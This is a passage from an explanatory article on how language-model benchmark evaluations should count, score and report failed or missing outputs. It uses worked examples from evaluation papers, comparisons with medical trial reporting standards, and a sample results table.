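If each case has an identifier, a reader can find the missing cases even when a file contains only the scored ones, by comparing its identifiers with those in the dataset and in the files for other models. Row numbers are unreliable because a program may have assigned them after the exclusions. The older lm-evaluation-harness code stores an identifier for each question, along with short codes calculated from the text of the question, the prompt and the answer. A reader can compare the prompt codes to check whether two models received exactly the same prompt.

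Matching the cases can reverse a comparison. Suppose Model A's file contains 160 of a benchmark's 200 cases, and Model B's contains all of them. The figures are invented:

| Cases | Right answers, Model A | Right answers, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The 160 that both files contain | 136 (85%) | 144 (90%) |
| The 40 missing from A's file | Unknown | 20 (50%) |
| Published score | 85% | 82% |

Model B scored higher than A on the cases that both files contain, even though A appears to lead by three points. B's results also show that the cases missing from A's file are much harder. Unless A is unusually good at those cases, it would have scored below 85% on the full set. Results from Roark's second parser and from Aarnes and Setty's further-trained copy of Qwen3-8B likewise showed how hard another system's missing cases were.

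Model B might struggle with the 40 cases for reasons that don't apply to A, so it is better to average the results of several models than to rely on one. If no other model's outputs are available, the reader can compare the length, subject or official difficulty rating of the missing and remaining cases. Finding no difference doesn't rule out bias, because the missing cases may be harder in a way that these measures don't capture.

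Reading some of the outputs can reveal problems that no calculation would. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter recommends spending an hour or two on a sample of the test data, the outputs and the evaluation results. In one experiment he helped check, two systems had identical scores because of a bug in preparing their outputs. A reader looking for dropped cases should sample the failures separately, since a random sample of 50 outputs would probably include only one or two if 3% had failed. Reading the failures shows whether the model gave no answer or the parser missed a good one.

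### How common is it?

The closest evidence on how often researchers exclude data improperly concerns human ratings. Thomson and colleagues set out to repeat six experiments in which people judged the output of language software. They chose the experiments systematically from papers published between 2018 and 2022. All six were flawed, and in three the researchers had inappropriately excluded raters or ratings. The paper with the overly strict limit is another case, from outside this sample.

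In some of the papers, researchers excluded participants whose answers seemed too far from what they expected, without recording a clear rule. In one case, they kept the full set of ratings only from the person they considered most experienced. Thomson and colleagues do not accuse anyone of dishonesty, and they did not name the papers, partly because they think such flaws may occur in every researcher's work.

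The rate of three in six is unreliable because the sample is so small. A 95% interval would run from about 12% to 88% even if the experiments were independent, and two of the three came from the same paper. The sample was also limited to authors who cooperated, and only 13% of those contacted were able and willing to supply what was needed to repeat their experiments. Thomson and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect fewer flaws in the other experiments.

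No comparable study seems to have measured how often papers drop language model outputs without reporting it. The rate for human ratings is a poor substitute, because a program applies the same rule to every case, which gives researchers less opportunity to remove individual results they find implausible. But a program can also drop cases that nobody decided to drop.

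## How should failures be scored and reported?

An evaluator who knows how many cases failed, and why, still has to turn the results into a score. There are six common options, and they measure different things:

| Option | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full-set score | How often a user who sends a case gets a right answer | Includes failures that the model did not cause |
| Valid-only score with coverage | How good the usable answers are, and how many there are | Readers may remember only the score |
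| Score after a fixed number of retries | How well a product with the same retry limit would do | Extra calls cost money and can hide unreliability |
| Partial credit | How much of each answer is right | The size of the credit is a matter of judgment |
| Worst-case bounds | The range of scores that the missing results allow | Often too wide to rank models |
| Inverse-probability weighting | The likely score if every output had been usable | Rests on an assumption that the data cannot confirm |

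For most benchmarks, the full-set score is the best main result, with the valid-only score and coverage next to it. Readers can calculate the worst-case bounds from these figures. The other three options suit particular kinds of test.

### Counting every failure as wrong

*JMed48k*, the benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals, unreadable replies, missing results and software errors as wrong, so every model's score covers the same 12,484 questions. The researchers explain that this stops a model from raising its score by declining hard questions. They add that a licensing exam tests whether answers are right, not whether a candidate knows when to abstain.

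This policy is fairer if the parser is generous, and theirs mostly is. It tries a series of rules before rejecting a reply, and accepts an option's label or full text, a phrase such as "the answer is", and the circled digits that Japanese exams use. However, it doesn't split a list written as a sentence, so a model that names both correct options in a sentence instead of the requested format is marked wrong.

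The benchmark gives no partial credit, so choosing one of two required options also earns nothing. An evaluator who wants to measure how much a model knows could award half a point instead, but would then need to penalize wrong options. Otherwise, a model could get full credit by selecting every option.

The researchers removed the same 93 questions from scoring for every model because the Japanese health ministry had withdrawn them or had not published a single usable answer. The questions remain in the released data with an empty answer field, so anyone can identify them.

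Counting failures as wrong is a cautious choice for a single score, but it can exaggerate the difference between two scores. When the researchers removed the images from 2,579 questions, they took the drop in accuracy as the images' contribution. Marking a model wrong for pointing out that the image is missing lowers its no-image score, which makes the images look more useful. The effect is probably modest, since only a small fraction of the GPT-5 models' replies pointed out a missing image, and the researchers also ran a check in which the models had to guess.

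### Reporting coverage next to the score

A valid-only score can be informative if readers see how many cases it covers. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) deleted the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice math questions and told models to abstain if no option was valid. Qwen3-8B abstained in 89.0% of its gradable replies, the second-highest rate among nine models. But only 76.9% of its replies were gradable, which Kim and Jung tell readers to take into account. Multiplying the two percentages gives an abstention rate of 68.4% across all replies, which would rank eighth if nearly all of the other models' replies were gradable.

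In other cases, the coverage figure shows that a system's lead doesn't depend on leaving out failures. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trains systems to describe a language model's internal state in words, then measures how well another model can answer questions from the descriptions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the model under study, its best system scored 0.624 and the strongest competitor 0.492. The paper reports their answer rates separately, as 88.9% and 100% respectively. Even if the scores leave out unanswered questions, counting those as zero would still put the best system ahead, 0.555 to 0.492.

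Some tests have no wrong answers, so a full-set score is impossible. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes everyday situations with two acceptable choices and measures how often a model picks, for example, the more secular one. It excludes refusals and unreadable replies, which made up 2,658 of 148,500 replies in English (1.79%).

To test whether the exclusions mattered, Didenko and colleagues filled the gaps with the most common answer to the same item. They then recalculated how well the models' rankings agreed across topics, roles, languages and settings. Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by no more than 0.0051. They also varied other decisions, such as whether to keep items with fewer than five usable replies. The conclusions held across all 48 versions of the analysis.

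The gap-filling test is weaker than it looks, because it filled only 1,518 of the 2,658 gaps. The other 1,140 apparently come from 38 cases in which a model gave no usable reply to an item in any of its 30 runs (38 × 30 = 1,140), leaving no common answer to copy. Three models each lost 11 of the 225 items this way. Counting all 11 as one choice and then all as the other would give worst-case bounds about five points apart for each model, which could change the order of models with similar scores.

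### Setting a limit on retries

Retries help when failures vary from one attempt to the next. If every attempt at every case has a 20% chance of producing unusable output, allowing two retries cuts the share of failed cases to 0.2³, or 0.8%, with an average of 1.24 calls per case. Retries don't help if the same cases fail every time, like the 38 in *GYROval*.

A score after retries fairly describes a product that retries in the same way. The evaluator should set the retry limit before the run and use it for every model. They should retry only after a failure that the product could detect without knowing the right answer, such as an empty reply, and then score the first usable reply, not the best one. Reporting the first-attempt score and the total number of calls as well shows how much the retries contributed.

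Network errors can have a separate, higher retry limit because they provide little evidence about the model. The evaluator should still report the cases that fail after every retry.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Inverse-probability weighting estimates what the score would have been without failures by giving more weight to usable cases that resemble the missing ones. In the earlier invented test of 500 easy and 500 hard cases, the model's valid-only score was 75.3%. The weighting aims to estimate the 70% that the model would have scored if every output had been usable.

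1. Record some information about every case, including the failures. In this test, it is the difficulty.
2. Estimate the chance of a usable output in each group. It is 475/500, or 0.95, for easy cases and 275/500, or 0.55, for hard ones.
3. Give each usable case a weight of one divided by that chance. Easy cases get about 1.05 and hard cases about 1.82, so each usable hard case also stands in for 0.82 missing ones.
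4. Divide the total weight of the right answers by the total weight of all usable cases.

The result is:

(427.5/0.95 + 137.5/0.55) / (475/0.95 + 275/0.55) = (450 + 250) / (500 + 500) = 70%

If the evaluator has recorded many features, such as subject, length and language, a statistical model can estimate the chance for each case.

The method fails if results are missing not at random, as does the simpler averaging by difficulty used earlier for this test. Omitting an important feature causes the same problem, because the usable cases then differ from the missing ones even when their recorded features match.

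Weighting also becomes unstable when one group has few usable outputs. If only five of the 500 hard cases were usable, each would have a weight of 100, and one more right answer among them would raise the overall score by ten points. If none were usable, the method could not estimate the score for hard cases.

Even when weighting works, it gives the model credit for answers it never returned. That is reasonable if an outage at the provider caused the failures. If the model caused them, the weighted score can help explain the result but should not replace the full-set score.

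### Three treatments of the same missing results

Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, used weighting alongside other treatments of missing results, so they can be compared on real data. Sixteen models worked on tasks that combined two subjects, and could answer, use a tool or pass the question on. Wang measured how often a model chose to answer in a subject where it was weak and got the answer wrong. In another condition, an outside program made that choice for the model. About 28% of the results were missing because calls to the models had failed.

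| Treatment of missing results | Failure rate, model decides | Failure rate, program decides | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 64.5% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Count them as failures | 70.6% | 34.9% | 55.5% |
| Weight the observed results | 64.6% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Assume a moderate departure from randomness | Not given | Not given | 12.3% to 77.8% |

The reductions don't quite match the failure rates, perhaps because Wang averaged each model's own reduction. The main text also gives slightly different figures of 73.5%, 55.9% and 73.5% for the first three treatments.

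Weighting barely changed the result, so the features Wang used probably did not distort it. This is weak reassurance, because weighting can't correct for features nobody recorded. Wang's tests indicated that the missing results were not missing completely at random.

Counting missing results as failures shrinks the reduction mainly because the same share of missing results raises a low failure rate more than a high one. If a share m of the results is missing and the observed failure rate is r, the rate rises by m × (1 − r). If we treat the average rates as if they came from one model, about 17% of the results were missing when the model decided and 20% when the program did. These shares are similar, but the failure rate rises by 6 points in the first condition and 16 in the second.

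The 55.5% figure is therefore a useful stress test but probably not the best estimate, because a failed network call is not the same as a confident wrong answer. The outside program reduced failures under every treatment in the table, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain, with a range from 12.3% to 77.8%. Wang calls that range "moderate", so the worst-case bounds would be wider.

### When the bounds reverse a result

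Missing results are especially troublesome when comparing two conditions, because each condition can lose different cases. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether the order of search results affects an agent's answer. In each of 200 fictional worlds, an agent saw the same results in two orders, one with a misleading document at the top and one with a correct document there.

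Anthropic's Fable 5 returned nothing in 40 runs with the misleading document first and in 34 with the correct one first. In the 135 complete pairs that remained, putting the misleading document first raised the rate of misleading answers by 9.6 points (95% interval 2.7 to 16.7).

For the worst-case bounds, Xiao and Yu used every available run, including those whose partner was missing. Their published bounds imply that Fable 5 gave 17 more misleading answers when the misleading document came first. The lower bound assumes that all 34 missing runs in the other condition would have ended in misleading answers, and that none of the 40 in this condition would have. The upper bound assumes the opposite:

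- Lower bound: (17 − 34)/200 = −8.5 points
- Upper bound: (17 + 40)/200 = +28.5 points

The missing runs could reverse the direction of the effect, although the confidence interval lies entirely above zero. Xiao and Yu therefore call the result uncertain. For Haiku 4.5, which lost only three runs, the bounds were +20.0 and +21.5 points.

In a second test, a user suggested a wrong answer before the search. Fable 5 lost 31 runs with the suggestion and 63 without it, and the bounds were −30 and +17 points. Xiao and Yu left Fable 5 out of that comparison because the losses differed by condition and might be related to how often the model hedged. They also repeated their significance tests with the missing results filled in as unfavorably as possible, and every main effect they had detected in the other models remained significant.

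Their paper accounts for all 41,400 submitted runs: 64 errors, 388 empty responses and 40,948 graded answers. The overall loss was only 1.1%, but all the empty responses came from Fable 5, which lost 19.6% of its runs testing the order of search results. Evaluators should therefore report losses for each model and condition as well as the total.

### What medicine settled earlier

Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem. In a randomized trial, they assign patients to a drug or a placebo at random, so the two groups are similar on average. Some patients then stop taking their pills, and if researchers analyze only those who continue, the groups may no longer be similar.

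The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial of heart drugs, reported in 1980 that in its placebo group, about 15% of the men who took at least 80% of their pills died within five years, compared with 28% of those who took fewer. The pills had no active ingredient, so the gap probably reflected differences between the men. Dropping the patients who didn't comply would have made even a placebo group look healthier.

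Intention-to-treat analysis prevents this by keeping all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to. Researchers still have to assume an outcome for patients they lose track of. Trials of methods for quitting smoking often count these patients as still smoking, much as a full-set score counts a missing answer as wrong.

CONSORT, a reporting standard for trials first published in 1996, calls for a flow diagram showing how many people joined, entered each group, completed the trial and were included in the analysis, with the reasons for losses at each stage. Such a diagram would have helped readers of *MIRROR*. Besides the 28% of missing results, Wang reports 39,150 valid records out of 46,914, a loss of about 17%, and says elsewhere that 3–4% of the records for the included models have a failed call. These figures may describe different sets of records, but readers can't easily reconcile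 them.

Diagnostic tests are an even closer parallel because they can produce unreadable results. Suppose doctors scan 100 people who have a disease. The scan detects it in 80, misses it in ten and is unreadable in ten. The detection rate is 80% if the unreadable scans are counted and 89% (80/90) if they are dropped. Under STARD, the reporting standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy, authors should report how they handled indeterminate and missing results. A table with a separate row for unreadable scans lets readers calculate both rates.

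The analogy with medical trials has limits. Trials rely on random assignment to make their groups comparable, while an evaluator can give every model the same questions. An evaluator can also rerun a failed call, but a researcher can't repeat a patient's participation in a five-year trial.

The most important difference is that a patient who leaves a trial has an outcome nobody observed, whereas a model that returns an unreadable reply has often already failed at the task, so scoring it zero records what happened. Cases lost to a network error or a broken judge are more like missing patients, because nobody knows how the model would have scored.

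### What conference checklists ask

Conference checklists for AI research have no direct counterpart to the flow diagram. The Responsible NLP Research checklist, which authors complete for major language-processing conferences, has items on dataset size, the settings of any evaluation software, and whether a result comes from a single run or an average. The checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has items on error bars and the experimental details that readers need to understand the results.

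In their 2025 versions, neither checklist had a question specifically about how many outputs the authors removed before scoring. Authors might mention exclusions under experimental details, but they could also answer every question honestly and leave them out. Adding one question would fix this: "For each model and condition, how many cases did you send, how many did you score, and what happened to the rest?"

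### A model report

The two tables below report a hypothetical evaluation with 1,000 questions about legal contracts. Each reply must contain an answer and a quotation copied from the contract. A program checks the quotation, then an LLM judge grades the answer. The evaluators allow two retries after a provider error and none after other failures.

| Stage or loss | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
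| **Cases sent** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Provider error after two retries | −6 | −4 |
| Empty reply | −4 | 0 |
| **Replies received** | 990 | 996 |
| Reply cut off at the length limit | −25 | −2 |
| Other parse failure | −35 | −8 |
| **Replies parsed** | 930 | 986 |
| Quotation not in the contract | −80 | −20 |
| **Replies matched to source** | 850 | 966 |
| No readable verdict from the judge | −5 | −5 |
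| **Cases scored** | 845 | 961 |
| Right | 676 | 730 |
| Wrong | 139 | 181 |
| Declined to answer | 30 | 50 |

The scores follow from these counts:

| Result | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| Valid-only score | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Full-set score | 67.6% | 73.0% |
| Bounds if only provider and judge failures are unknown | 67.6–68.7% | 73.0–73.9% |
| Worst-case bounds | 67.6–83.1% | 73.0–76.9% |

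The narrower bounds count empty replies, parse failures and invented quotations as model failures. Only the cases that the provider or the judge lost (11 for Model X and nine for Model Y) remain unresolved. Under these bounds, Y is clearly ahead on this set of questions, although X has the higher valid-only score.

The worst-case bounds overlap, but Y's lead doesn't depend on how the parser treated replies that were cut off or unreadable. If all of those replies had been right, X would have scored 73.6% and Y 74.0%. The order could change if many of X's mismatched quotations were acceptable, for example because the program rejected differences in punctuation, so the evaluators should read those 80 replies before they publish the ranking.

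One sentence is enough in the abstract: "Model Y scored 73.0% on all 1,000 cases and 76.0% on the 961 with usable output." The paper should also give a confidence interval for the full-set score, because the bounds cover only the uncertainty from missing results, not the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

With the paper, the evaluators should release:

- a record of every attempt at every case, with the same case identifiers for all models
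- the raw reply or error message, including those from failed cases
- the parser's output, the verdict and the reason for any exclusion
- the scoring code and its settings, including the retry and length limits
- the exclusion rules and the date on which the evaluators set them

Keeping the raw replies lets evaluators correct mistakes later. Xiao and Yu discovered that their judges had seen only the first 2,000 characters of some answers. Because they had kept the full text, they could regrade all 342 affected answers, and 35 grades changed. Evaluators who can't publish the replies for privacy or copyright reasons can still release the identifiers, reasons for exclusion and verdicts, which are enough to recalculate every score in the table.
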